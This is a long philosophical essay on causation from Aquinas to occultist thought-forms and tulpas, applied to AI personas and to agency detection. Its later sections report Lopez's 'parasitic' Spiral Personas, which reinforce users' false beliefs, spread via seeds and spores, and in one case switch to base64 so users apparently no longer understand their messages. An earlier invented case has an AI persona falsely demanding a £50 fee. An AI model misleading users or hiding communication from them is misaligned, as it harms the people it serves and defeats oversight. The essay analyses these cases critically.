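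Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French priest and philosopher, reached occasionalism by a different argument. He held that a true cause is one whose effect must follow, and that only the will of an all-powerful God meets this condition. When one ball strikes another, the collision is just the occasion on which God moves the second ball, according to a general law. Likewise, when a woman wills her arm to rise, her willing is just the occasion on which God raises it. She doesn't know which nerves she would need to work, so Malebranche denied that she could work them herself.

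Aquinas argued against the earlier occasionalists that if God alone acts, and acts in the same way everywhere, it should make no difference whether there is fire or ice under the pot. Natural science would also be impossible, because we learn what a thing is from what it does, and on this view it does nothing. Malebranche's general laws answer much of this. If God always follows the rule that fire goes with heat and ice with cold, a scientist can discover the rule and predict the water's temperature. Silva notes that occasionalism suited the new physics of the seventeenth century, which looked for laws connecting events and gave up looking for powers inside things. But the laws don't answer Aquinas's further objection that it would be pointless, and so unworthy of a wise God, to make a fire that contributes nothing.

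Other theists, by contrast, hold that God keeps the fire and its power in existence, and that the fire then does the heating by itself. The philosopher Simon Kittle calls this view "mere conservationism" in his 2022 paper *God is (Probably) a Cause among Causes*. An electricity company is related to a kettle in roughly this way. The kettle would stop heating at once if the company cut the supply, but we don't say that the company boiled the water. Aquinas's view, which philosophers call concurrence, adds that God also acts directly in the heating.

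The further claim that each agent produces the whole effect is hard to justify. Kittle quotes the Franciscan Peter Olivi, who objected in the thirteenth century that one action cannot come totally and immediately from two agents. If the fire, with its God-given power, is enough to heat the water, God seems to have nothing left to do. The comparison with the axe doesn't fully remove the difficulty. The craftsman supplies the force and the aim, and the axe supplies the edge. Neither could make the cut alone, and a physicist could describe both contributions in the same terms. The example shows that two things can together produce an effect that nobody can divide between them, but not that each could produce all of it.

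None of these theories makes God's action depend on belief. Aquinas says that all activity would cease if God stopped supplying creatures with power, and he doesn't make this depend on what anyone thinks. A fire heats a pot whether or not the pot's owner believes in God. If such a God exists, the effects are direct in the sense used here, since they would remain even if nobody believed. Belief is also something creatures do, so when a pilgrim leaves a coin at a shrine because she believes a legend, Aquinas would count her belief among the secondary causes and attribute the gift wholly to God as well.

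### Farrer and the causal joint

Austin Farrer, an Oxford theologian, revived the idea in the 1960s under the name "double agency". He held that God acts in and through what creatures do, without forcing or competing with them, so that both God and the creature really cause the event. Tracy points out in the encyclopedia entry *Double Agency* that free human acts are especially difficult for this view. If a woman freely forgives her brother, a defender of double agency has to say in what sense the forgiving is also God's.

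Critics asked where the two kinds of cause meet, a point theologians call the causal joint. Farrer refused to describe it and said nobody could. Christopher Southgate, in Counterbalance's *Neo-Thomist Views of Divine Action*, gives two reasons that defenders of such views offer. They say God's way of causing is unlike any other, so our terms don't fit it. They add that we have no control experiment. On this view nothing happens without God, so we can't compare a fire that has God's help with one that doesn't to see what the help adds.

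The physicist and priest John Polkinghorne called Farrer's account "theological doublespeak". Southgate agrees that a satisfactory analogy is hard to find, and thinks the most pleasing may be Tom Settle's picture of a ballroom dancer whose partner leads her. But the partner leads by pressing on her back and hand. This makes the two dancers agents of the same order, and Aquinas thought that one act could not have two agents of the same order.

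Silva thinks that Polkinghorne and others have blamed Aquinas for Farrer's not explaining how God's action joins with a creature's. Farrer called this a mystery, whereas Aquinas offered the four ways of causing another's action. Silva argues that critics usually mention only that God gives and preserves creatures' powers, and leave out that God also applies those powers and uses creatures as instruments. The last two are meant to explain how God can do something in particular, such as answer a prayer.

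### Kittle's case that God is one cause among others

Many recent theologians defend the distinction by saying that God is not "a cause among causes" and that the word "cause" applies to God only by analogy. Kittle accepts that words can work by analogy. For example, we call both Andrew and an apple healthy, but it doesn't follow that the apple is flourishing, because we call it healthy only for its effect on Andrew's health. But this explanation isn't available for God and creatures, since each is supposed to perform acts of its own.

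When people say that someone caused an event, they usually assume that she had some control over it, and that if she caused all of it, nobody else did. According to Kittle, these theologians keep the assumption about control when they talk about God, because they want God to guide the world, but drop the one about sole causes because it conflicts with their doctrine. He calls this special pleading and asks for a reason to keep one and drop the other, besides the wish to save the doctrine.

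He also argues that the distinction would not help much even if someone could defend it. The theologians he discusses want God to guide history without breaking the laws of nature. Suppose those laws already settle that there will be a storm on Saturday. God, as primary cause, acts in every gust, but only in the way the laws require, and so can't stop the storm. God could have prevented it only by choosing different laws or a different start for the universe.

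Now suppose the laws leave some events open, so that an atom may or may not decay today. God could guide the world by settling which of these events happen, but God would then be one cause among others, acting where nature leaves room. If God leaves these events unsettled, the distinction again adds nothing to God's control.

The best-known Thomist replies were written for earlier critics. *In Defense of Double Agency in Evolution* (Austriaco 2003) argues that five of them misunderstood the account of causes behind the classical doctrine. Silva quotes Austriaco's example of a mutation in FOXP2, a gene that Austriaco connects with the origin of human language. Radiation damaged the DNA, and the enzyme that repaired it made a mistake. Austriaco says that God made the enzyme prone to error and knew from eternity that it would exist at that time and place. On his account, the mutation was both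 random in nature and part of God's plan. Silva also cites William Carroll, who holds that God is powerful enough to cause chance events to be chance events, and so needs no gap in nature to act through.

In the storm example, Kittle imagines God facing a world already under way and wanting to change its course. Drawing on these replies, a Thomist can answer that God is outside time and wills the whole of history at once, including Saturday's storm and Friday's prayers about it. But this answer depends on God's eternity rather than on the distinction between primary and secondary causes. Southgate warns that a God who produces the whole span of time in one act leaves little room for real freedom in anyone else. The answer also makes guidance a matter of choosing which world to create, which Kittle already allows for. He seems to be right that the distinction does not by itself explain how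 God guides anything.

### Machine learning as an instrument

In *Tools are for the worker* (2024), Andrew Davison, the Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford, applies this tradition's account of tools to AI. He argues that machine learning is an instrumental cause and that its human makers and users are the principal agents. On his definition, an instrument acts only because an agent moves it.

Davison treats AI software as an instrument that contributes to what its user does. In *AI meets theology*, he told his college, Christ Church, Oxford, that with instruments "they don't act; we act with them". He also allowed that a chisel in a sense produces the statue, although it is truer to say that the sculptor does. In *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture* (2025), for school pupils, he adds that tools let us do things we could not do otherwise and that a tool's nature leaves a trace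 on the work. He would have preferred the name "extended intelligence", because the person using the computer is still the intelligent party.

The title of his article comes from Aquinas, who said that people should make tools for the good of whoever uses them. This is good advice, but it works best when it is clear who is using the tool. A sculptor owns her chisel and decides what to carve with it. An AI persona may be used by both a customer and the company that provides it, because the company can design it to serve its own interests, for instance by steering complaints away from refunds.

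It is also unclear how closely an agent has to move an instrument. A chisel stops when the hand stops, but an AI agent can start a job on a set date, under an instruction that someone wrote months ago. Aquinas described something similar when he called a servant an animate instrument, one that receives an order and then moves itself to carry it out. But a servant has a will, and Davison does not think today's computers are even intelligent. An AI agent depends less on its user than a chisel does and, if Davison is right, has less of a mind than a servant.

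### One email and four causes

In an invented case, a letting agency runs a persona called Nora for its landlords. One landlord types a request to remind a tenant, Mr Hale, that his rent is late. Nora's email goes out a few seconds later. It is polite and accurate except for one sentence, which says he also owes a £50 late fee under his lease. The lease contains no such fee. The model has misread a clause about replacing lost keys, and Mr Hale pays the £50.

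| Who or what | What it contributed | What a different contribution would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | trained the model, some months earlier | how well the model reads leases |
| The operator (the agency) | the name Nora, an email account, the lease files and an instruction to mention late fees | whether emails mention fees at all |
| The user (the landlord) | the request | who receives an email, and what it is about |
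| The model | the wording and the command to send it | every sentence, including the false one |

If any one of the four had been missing, Mr Hale would not have received this email. All four were therefore necessary, and giving each of them full credit would count the email four times. Changing one feature at a time is more informative. Suppose the agency runs the same request 1,000 times on a test copy, and the false fee appears in 80 of the emails. The fee disappears when the agency deletes the instruction about fees, and also when it keeps the instruction but switches to a model that reads leases better.

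Each change prevents all 80 errors. If we credit each party with the errors it could have prevented, the agency and the developer get 80 each, which adds up to 160 when there were only 80 errors. This happens because each error needed both the instruction and the weak reading, as some gifts at the shrine needed both the legend and the belief. So Aquinas was right that credit for one effect need not be divided into shares that add up to the whole. A court that orders someone to repay Mr Hale may still have to divide the bill, but it will need legal rules to do so.

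Several of Silva's four ways fit the case well. The model can send email only because the agency gave it an account, and it loses that power when the agency changes the password. Aquinas, in *Summa Contra Gentiles* III, c. 67, attributes whatever a power does to the one who gave it, and a tenant who complains to the agency about Nora reasons the same way. The landlord applies the power by directing it at Mr Hale, as the workman brings the axe to a piece of wood. Neither the landlord nor the agency made the model, but the workman need not have made his axe. The instrument also produces an effect beyond its own power. Any program can produce the words "your rent is late", but they count as a reminder from the landlord only because the program is working for him.

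In Aquinas's account, God is the one primary cause that gives a creature its power to act, preserves that power and applies it. No single party does all of this for the model. The developer shaped it, the agency connected it, the landlord directed it, and perhaps another company keeps the servers running. These parties are all creatures of the same order, and they can get in each other's way and blame one another.

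The developer is the worst fit for God's role. Aquinas quotes Augustine's remark that a builder can leave and his house will still stand, whereas the world would vanish if God withdrew from it. If the agency keeps its own copy of the model, the developer is like the builder. Nora would still write to Mr Hale even if the developer went bankrupt. Aquinas also distinguishes causes that must keep acting from those that need not. A hand has to keep moving a stick for the stick to move a stone, but a man can have children after his own father has died. A developer that only trained the model is an earlier cause, like the father. One that also runs the model on its own servers does keep it going, but only in the way an electricity company keeps a kettle going.

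A developer might borrow another of Aquinas's arguments to escape blame. Aquinas says that a limping man's movement comes from his power of walking, and its unevenness from his crooked leg. In the same way, he attributes whatever is real in a bad act to God and the fault to the creature. The developer could say that it supplied the ability to read leases, and that a badly scanned file caused the mistake. This might be a good defence if the scan was bad, but in this case the clause was legible, so the fault lay in the model's reading, which the developer had trained. Aquinas has a similar problem, since he holds that God also gave the leg its form.

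The cases also differ in intention. Aquinas's God knows and wills what happens through every creature, but the developer has never heard of Mr Hale, the agency wanted its emails to mention real fees, and the landlord wanted only a reminder. None of these people meant to demand £50 that Mr Hale did not owe. The model could still be a tool, since a carpenter whose saw slips also makes a cut he didn't intend. Unlike the scratch from a slipping saw, though, the model's error was a clear demand with a reason attached, and Mr Hale paid because he understood it. Davison could call the sentence a trace of the tool, but it is a much larger trace than a chisel leaves because it includes a claim about the lease that none of the people had made.

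## Tulpas, thoughtforms and egregores as characters that seem to act by themselves

Nora's email contained a sentence that none of the people involved had chosen. Some people say that characters in their own heads also produce sentences they didn't choose. They cultivate a tulpa, an imagined companion, until it seems to think and speak by itself, and then its remarks surprise or contradict them. The remarks come from the same brain that is surprised by them, with no hidden priest or server involved.

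### From thought-forms to tulpas

The idea that thoughts can become beings entered modern occultism largely through Theosophy, a movement that began in New York in 1875 and combined Western magic with Hindu and Buddhist teachings. According to *Thoughtforms*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, claims by the engineer George Felt prompted the movement's founding. Felt said he could make spirits visible, as he believed Egyptian priests had done. Although he failed at the early meetings, the idea survived.

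In *Thought-Forms*, Besant and Leadbeater (1901) taught that thinking shapes a fine, invisible matter into forms. A form may look like the thinker or an object, or it may express a feeling through a shape and colour of its own. A passage reproduced in Universal Freemasonry's *The Form and its Effect* describes such a thought as becoming, for a time, "a kind of living creature", with the thought as its soul and the matter as its body.

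The explorer Alexandra David-Néel, who made the tulpa famous, presented it in *Magic and Mystery in Tibet* (1931) as a Tibetan practice she had tried herself. As the anthropology blog Savage Minds retells her story, she created a "jolly monk" whom other people mistook for a real man. He then became sinister and unruly, and she had to dissolve him. She is the only witness to this, including what the other people saw.

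The Tibetan word behind "tulpa" means an emanation. It usually refers to a body in which a buddha or an advanced teacher appears, and Tibetan Buddhists regard the Dalai Lamas as emanations of the bodhisattva of compassion. In *Tracking the Tulpa*, Mikles and Laycock (2015) concluded that the modern idea of a tulpa, an imaginary companion that can defy its maker, owes more to Theosophy than to Tibetan Buddhism. Drawing on their work, the Psi Encyclopedia reports virtually no Tibetan record of a tulpa turning against its maker. People who make tulpas today therefore can't cite centuries of Tibetan experience as evidence that their tulpas really act by themselves.

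### How people make one

The anthropologist Samuel Veissière spent ten months studying an online community whose members call themselves tulpamancers. Veissière (2015), in *Varieties of Tulpa Experiences*, describes a practice that people learn from guides and forums:

1. The host, as the community calls the maker, chooses a body and a personality. Many tulpas are human, but others are elves, dragons or characters from *My Little Pony*. The host may also imagine a place to meet, often called a "wonderland".
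2. In the "forcing" stage, which typically lasts up to four months, the host concentrates on the tulpa, pictures it and builds up its traits.
3. The host waits for a response that doesn't feel like her own thought. It may be a voice, a touch, an image or a feeling.
4. With practice, the responses come without effort. Experienced hosts who want to get rid of a tulpa find it very hard, and Veissière places the difficulty somewhere between correcting one's posture and unlearning the piano.

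One of his informants, a student, was walking to class in clothes that were too thin. She said that her tulpa noticed, took off his coat and put it round her shoulders, and that she felt warmer and could feel the extra layer.

Veissière asked 73 tulpamancers how real their tulpas felt. About half called them somewhat real, and distinct both from physical people and from their own thoughts. 37% said their tulpas felt as real as a physical person. Only 4.6%, three or four people, could not tell their tulpas from other people, and only these respondents heard and saw them outside their heads. In a separate group of 118, 76.5% thought tulpas were products of the mind, while 8.5% thought they were supernatural beings from outside it. Most hosts, then, experienced another being but didn't think one had entered their heads.

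The respondents were mostly young, white and middle class, and many had turned to the practice out of loneliness. In a survey aimed at people with mental illnesses, 93.7% of the 33 who answered said that having a tulpa had improved their condition. But people who try to make a tulpa and fail, or who dislike the result, probably leave the forums. If 100 people tried and the 60 who got nothing from it left, 94% of the remaining 40 could report improvement, even though only 38 of the original 100 had improved. Veissière also relied on self-reports and adapted some of the psychological scales himself. His results describe what committed tulpamancers experience but are weak evidence that tulpas relieve loneliness or illness.

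In a 2023 paper, the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and colleagues compared tulpamancers with other people who hear voices without being ill, in groups that hear from gods, spirits and the dead. They found that people in each group learn to tell the other being's voice from their own. This fits Luhrmann's earlier finding that evangelical Christians who hear God have usually practised, and that some people have more talent for it than others. The comparison is based on what these groups teach and report, so it can't show whether the training produces new experiences or new ways of describing familiar ones.

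### Novelists whose characters disobey

Many novelists report something similar without trying to create a companion. The psychologists Marjorie Taylor, Sara Hodges and Adèle Kohányi interviewed fifty fiction writers for a 2003 study of what they called the illusion of independent agency. In this illusion, a character seems to its creator to think, speak or act on its own. They found some sign of it in 92% of the writers. Published writers described it more often and in more detail than unpublished ones, and the writers as a group were more likely than other people to remember having a pretend friend as children.

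Taylor and her colleagues suggested that the illusion of characters acting by themselves might come with expertise. A beginner has to work out what a jealous sister would say at a funeral, but a novelist who has written her for two years may think of the line without effort, much as a fluent speaker talks without working through grammar rules. If the plot requires the sister to forgive everyone and only spiteful lines come to mind, the novelist will feel that the character is refusing.

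The study can't establish that practice causes the illusion. People whose characters seem to speak on their own may find writing easier and so be more likely to publish. Writers may also exaggerate the experience because it makes a good interview answer. Still, the tulpamancers and the novelists both spent months imagining one character in detail before it seemed to act alone, as one would expect if imagining the character had become automatic with practice.

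### What the surprise shows

When a tulpa's remark surprises its host, we learn only that she did not notice herself composing it, which doesn't show that someone else composed it. People often fail to notice their own minds at work. A forgotten name comes back while they are washing up, and in dreams they argue with people whose replies they can't predict.

A stronger claim would be that the tulpa knows or can do something its host cannot. Some reports seem to support this, though the host's own perception and memory could explain them. One host with autism told Veissière that he had become better at reading other people, but that he might be relying on his tulpa to recognise things he missed. A person can register a friend's frown without being aware of it until a "tulpa" points it out. Another host's tulpa spoke English with a Japanese accent, although the host was not proficient in Japanese.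 Imitating an accent takes only some memory of having heard it.

A sums test would be more informative. Suppose a host can do 20 simple sums a minute, and she works on one list while her tulpa works on another. If they finished 20 between them in a minute, they would seem to be sharing a single capacity. If they finished 40, psychologists would have to revise their view of how much one brain can do at once, but one brain would still have done all the sums.

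Philip K. Dick's test, that reality is what doesn't go away when you stop believing in it, gives an odd result for an established tulpa, because a host may decide that nobody is there and still hear the voice out of habit. The voice would then be a direct effect in the narrow sense that it no longer depends on her beliefs about the tulpa, although she could hardly have formed the habit without treating the tulpa as someone. The tulpa can still affect other people only through what she does, such as phoning her brother to apologise when it tells her to.

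### When a group produces the character

In the 1970s, some people in Toronto invented an English aristocrat named Philip, memorised his life story and held séances for him. They eventually heard raps in answer to their questions, and the answers essentially matched the story they had made up. The Psi Encyclopedia treats this as suggestive evidence that minds can create independent communicators. More likely, the sitters produced the raps without realising it, just as the bearers of an Egyptian god's boat may have unknowingly steered it. This would also explain why the answers matched the story so well.

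In occultism, an egregore is a being that supposedly arises from a group's shared thought and then influences the group. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit uses the word without the occult claim. His definition builds on memes, which are pieces of culture that people copy, such as phrases, customs or ideas. Some memes help each other spread. "Our saint protects the town", "closing your shop honours the saint" and "people who open on the feast day bring bad luck" spread more easily together than alone. Kulveit defines an egregore as the observable form of such a set, roughly as an animal is the observable form of its genes. The word applies only when people who share the ideas act together so consistently that we can predict them better by treating them as a single agent with goals.

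In the feast-day town, someone who says that the town "wants" its shops shut will correctly predict next year's closures, even if hardly anyone believes in the saint and every shopkeeper would rather open. But if the shopkeepers then learn how few customers would object to open shops, the agent model gives no reason to expect any change, while a model of the shopkeepers' own estimates predicts that many will open. The egregore is a useful summary while people's expectations hold steady, but it adds no cause beyond what those people think and do.

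Kulveit also describes a version that runs partly on AI systems, with ideas that spread through prompts, habits of conversation and AI personas as well as through people. These ideas could benefit one carrier and harm another, for example by keeping a persona in use while it misleads its user. Kulveit's idea became less abstract when people began copying personas between chats.

### Personas that spread between chats

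For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) went through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. In a typical case, a user of ChatGPT's 4o model later said they had "awakened" their AI in April 2025. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often started by pasting in a "seed", a short prompt meant to bring out a persona. Around May, the typical user began posting on the persona's behalf, usually long texts about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Lopez named these characters Spiral Personas.

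Many of these users then published seeds of their own. They also made what Lopez calls spores, files that define a particular persona in enough detail for it to continue in a new chat or another company's model. By July some accounts contained almost nothing written by a human. The activity declined in August, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's withdrawal of the 4o model. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and a campaign brought the model back within days.

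From these observations, Lopez inferred that most of the personas are parasites, mainly because they reinforce their users' false beliefs. She noted that a parasite needn't intend any harm. She also concluded that the agent is the persona rather than the model, because once a user had a persona, most large models could keep it going. She considered it possible that the personas sincerely want what they ask for, or that they are a clumsy first attempt at a takeover. She thought it most likely that the parasitic pattern had emerged without a plan, through personas that were mostly not malicious.

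Her method can make the personas look better at spreading than they are. Suppose 10,000 people meet such a character, 200 post about it and 9,800 forget it. Someone searching Reddit will find only the 200, nearly all of whom are spreading the persona. The same problem affects her list of the strongest predictors, which includes heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. She didn't compare these users with others on the same forums, and people who post about awakened AIs on mystical forums will tend to be interested in mysticism.

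Lopez also tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5 and got a persona of the right kind about half the time. This suggests that the seeds have some effect, but she didn't say how many times she tried or how often the model behaved that way without a seed. A fuller test would run many seeds and many ordinary openings on several models. If one seed produced the same character on every model, the character would come from the seed's text. It would come mostly from the model if every seed produced the same spirals on one model and something different on another.

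### What the critics said

One commenter on Lopez's post favoured the second possibility and compared the personas to prion diseases. A misfolded protein makes its neighbours misfold but passes on very little information, because they could already fold that way. A seed might likewise trigger a state that the model can already enter. Kulveit, who also commented, thought the ingredients were older than 2025. He pointed to Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in 2023, and to LaMDA, the Google model that the engineer Blake Lemoine declared sentient in 2022. If labs removed the spirals from their training data, he expected the ingredients to recombine in another form.

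The commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had left out the users' beliefs. One could describe Christianity, he wrote, as a text that infects people and makes them build large halls for reading it aloud, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. He argued that if the users believe a sentient being is in trouble, posting its manifesto is misguided altruism, and calling it infection explains nothing. Another commenter answered that an idea's spread doesn't depend on its truth. Nostalgebraist agreed but said it does depend on why people choose to pass the idea on, and that nobody could predict which ideas will spread without knowing this.

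Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the motive, and that the personas also inflated users' sense of their own importance. In her view, the users' consent doesn't settle the matter, because someone can be glad to carry a parasite. That is a fair point about harm, but nostalgebraist was asking why users post, which a Reddit history can't show. Interviews with users who posted and users who didn't would help.

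*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, extends the biological comparison but disputes what the parasite is. It argues that the pattern of information is what replicates, and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that harms people. The post also predicts that patterns will specialise. Those that depend on a long private relationship should become gentler, because a user who ends up in hospital stops chatting. Those that need only a manifesto uploaded to the internet can spread even if they ruin the person who uploads it. If the personas still look and behave alike by late 2026, the post says, that will count against strong selection.

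### Where the myths come from

Users who had never met arrived at the same spirals, and some were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights. Lopez took the convergence as a sign of real agency, but the users were relying on the same few models, which were trained on much the same text.

In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the anthropologist Beth Singler analysed two long conversations that Shanahan held with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, one of 43,000 words and one of 14,000. In the second, the model's character spoke as Maitreya, the Buddha of the future, and as a devouring goddess. Shanahan and Singler found images and terms from Hinduism, Gnosticism, Theosophy, *The Matrix* and writings about superintelligence, including a serpent that swallows its own tail and the word "egregore", but no terms specific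 to Islam. An AI could thus describe itself in vocabulary that Besant had helped to popularise.

Shanahan, the user, shaped these conversations heavily by asking for Maitreya and for the goddess and urging the model to go deeper. In the first conversation, it wrote in "whispers" only when he did. When he suggested a cup of tea, it began to sip, but it never introduced an imaginary object of its own. We can't infer what happens to ordinary users from two conversations with one expert who was trying to get unusual results. But the conversations show how a persona can seem to reveal a hidden self when it is combining material from old books with its user's hints, and why thousands of people might separately receive similar revelations.

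### Words from outside the head

A tulpa and a Spiral Persona may say similar things, but a data centre computes the persona's words. A tulpa can speak with a Japanese accent, but it can't translate a Japanese letter that its host can't read. A chatbot persona often can translate a letter its user can't read, so it passes a test that a tulpa should fail, but this shows only that the model contains information the user lacks.

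Other people can also read the persona's reply, whereas only the host hears a tulpa. A company can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did, but nobody can remove a tulpa from its host's head. The tulpa seems more independent in one respect, because it can offer its host a coat on the way to class, while the chatbots of early 2024, as Shanahan and Singler explain, computed nothing between a reply and the user's next message.

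In most of the cases Lopez describes, a persona spread only when someone pasted the seed, published the spore or carried a message from one chat to another. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and Lopez presumed that their users no longer knew what the messages contained. If she was right, the users had to go along with the conversation but did not have to believe or even understand it.

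Money can spread a persona's ideas in the same way. Shanahan and Singler describe Terminal of Truths, an AI agent trained partly on mystical conversations between two copies of Claude. The agent posted on X about a coming creature called Goatseus Maximus. An anonymous person created a cryptocurrency with that name, the agent endorsed it, and within little more than a week the coins had a market value of over $500 million. The agent had written the prophecy, but people created and bought the coin. Someone who thought the prophecy was a joke could still buy the coin if she expected to sell it for more.

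## Why people see minds in gods and chatbots

Many users who "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT were sure they had met someone, and a worshipper may be just as sure that someone hears her prayers. They share a bias that psychologists call agency detection, the tendency to infer that a purposeful agent caused what one perceives. Psychologists have studied it mainly to explain belief in gods. Anyone who judges whether a god or persona acts by itself may have the same bias, because they have the same kind of mind.

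### The cheaper mistake

In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie traced religion to a sensible habit. When people can't tell what something is, they bet on the possibility that matters most to them, which is usually that it is a person or has a person's traits. A hiker who sees a dark shape that might be a bear or a boulder is safer assuming it's a bear, because being wrong does little harm, while the opposite mistake could kill her. Guthrie's *Religion as Anthropomorphism* (2016) compares this habit to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should bet on God because so much is at stake.

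Suppose the hiker loses 1 point for walking around a suspicious shape and 1,000 points for walking into a bear. She meets 100 such shapes, one of which is a bear. If she avoids them all, she loses 100 points, a tenth of what she would lose by ignoring them, even though she is wrong about 99 of them. Avoiding every shape becomes the worse choice only if fewer than one in 1,000 is a bear.

This arithmetic justifies walking around the shape, but not believing that it is an agent. The hiker can think the shape is probably a boulder and still avoid it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Guthrie must also assume that evolution made people cautious by making them see agents, but it might have made them cautious without doing so.

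The psychologist Justin Barrett turned the idea into the hypothesis that people have a hyperactive agency detection device (HADD), which makes them sense an agent on very slight evidence. Greenway and Barrett describe someone who wonders whether an unseen being was involved after a falling tree narrowly misses them. Barrett accepts that people dismiss most such impressions and only occasionally build one up into a spirit or a god. His review *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000) argued that ordinary thinking can support seemingly extraordinary religious ideas.

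### What the experiments found

If people have such a device, they should report an agent that isn't there more often than they miss one that is. Willard and Russell-Wilks find that no compelling evidence for this has emerged in almost 30 years. They cite a 2019 study by Maij and others in which people tended to assume no agent was there when the cues were ambiguous. People do see faces in clouds, but they correct the impression within about a quarter of a second.

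Expectations seem to matter more than visibility when people detect other beings. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Marc Andersen and others in which people walked through a virtual forest and reported any beings they detected. The researchers told them that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, though the forest was empty. People made more false reports in mist than in clear air, but the chance they had been told made a larger difference.

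Reinecke and colleagues use this experiment to suggest that hyperactive agency detection may explain why people see minds in chatbots. Willard and Russell-Wilks treat it as evidence against Barrett, because the belief came first and produced the detection. Willard and Russell-Wilks's reading seems better, since the experiment shows how someone who expects spirits might come to perceive one, but not where that expectation came from. They also describe a 2024 study by Szymanek and others, in which people listened for voices in noise. Those who expected many voices heard some that weren't there, while those who expected few missed real ones. A detection device built for safety should have made mostly the first kind of error.

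The psychologist Michiel van Elk found a link between detecting agents and some supernatural beliefs, but later work suggested that the beliefs caused the detection. He and the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen have since proposed that people learn general beliefs, such as that God exists, mostly from their culture, and that feelings of a presence then help them form personal beliefs, such as that God visited them last night.

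Greenway and Barrett concede that there is little evidence that people who detect agents more readily are more committed to a god, but they reply that the theory never predicted such a link. Their reply is reasonable. Most children who speak Finnish learned it by hearing it, but sharper hearing doesn't make a child more likely to speak Finnish. Similarly, if everyone has the agent-detecting device, culture could account for the differences in belief. But the reply doesn't address Maij's result, which casts doubt on whether anyone has the device.

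Willard and Russell-Wilks think people invent supernatural agents mainly to explain important things they can't otherwise explain. They retell the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's story of a granary that collapsed on some Azande people in central Africa. The Azande knew termites had weakened it, but they wanted to know why it fell at that moment on those people, and their answer was witchcraft. Explaining a storm by someone's anger also suggests a response, which is to calm whoever is angry. Later generations add details, rules and rituals.

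This theory can explain why people stopped blaming spirits for diseases once they had heard of germs, which Barrett's device can't easily explain. But much of the theory's support comes from research on why people attribute intentions to things like the weather, so that support is indirect evidence about how anyone first came to believe in a god.

### Detecting an agent without attributing a mind

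A deer that runs from a wolf has detected an agent, but it needn't consider what the wolf believes. Willard and Russell-Wilks stress that people and many animals can recognise goal-directed behaviour quickly, while reasoning about another being's thoughts takes effort. Most gods also have no body that someone could see. A farmer who thinks a god flooded his field has usually inferred the god's anger from the flood without detecting an agent.

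In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly everyone described a human drama of anger or jealousy. Barrett's supporters often cite this as an example of over-detection, but Heider and Simmel had made the shapes move like agents. Willard and Russell-Wilks argue that the viewers correctly detected the experimenters' minds and described the scene Heider and Simmel meant to portray.

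Conversation is a particularly strong cue. In one experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe, babies about a year old watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box rotated, the babies followed its "gaze", as they would a person's. They treated the box as an agent, but the experiment doesn't show that they thought it had beliefs or feelings. An adult who says "please" to a chatbot may likewise be treating it as an agent without thinking it has beliefs or feelings.

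### Where God and a robot fell

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 completed online surveys to find out what people mean by having a mind. In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters, two at a time, on a single question. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. The characters included a frog, a dog, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that made faces and babbled.

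The researchers averaged each character's scores and looked for capacities that rose and fell together. If characters who score high on hunger also score high on fear, one underlying dimension may account for both. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation. The researchers called one "experience", meaning the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and the other "agency", meaning the capacity to do things such as plan, remember, communicate and control oneself.

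Respondents saw God as having a great deal of agency but little experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarises their view of the robot Kismet as moderate agency and low experience. They thus thought that both God and Kismet could act more than they could feel.

People thought characters with more agency were more deserving of punishment for causing a death, and they would have found it more painful to harm characters with more experience. Someone can therefore blame a chatbot for bad advice without thinking that deleting it would hurt it.

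The respondents were mostly white, 70% were Christian, and their average age was 30. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reports that respondents who were more religious gave God more agency, so God's position depends on who answers. Later researchers have also questioned the two dimensions. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Probing How Americans Think About Mental Life* (2017) argues that they may describe how people tell beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life. Comparing dogs with robots, for example, groups hunger with joy because a dog has both and a robot seems to have neither, although hunger belongs to the body and joy needn't. The psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues proposed three groups instead, which they called body, heart and mind. That division might suit chatbots better, because a user can think a chatbot is fond of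 her without thinking it gets hungry.

People may also dislike the thought of a machine that feels. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) had 45 people, with an average age of 19, read about an imaginary supercomputer. Those who read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions rated their unease at an average of 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.36 for those who read that it could plan and act by itself and 1.22 for those who read only that it was powerful. Gray and Wegner expected that a chatbot conveying emotions might be unnerving too. Users who fell in love with a chatbot evidently either never felt this unease or got over it.

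### What people attribute to language models

Survey estimates of how many people think AI is conscious vary widely, partly because the questions differ. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review, cites a representative survey in which about 20% of US adults judged that sentient AI already existed. It also cites a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, in which most US participants saw some chance that language models have conscious experience. Someone who puts that chance at 5% would belong to this majority but would probably not say that sentient AI already exists. According to the review, people still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things.

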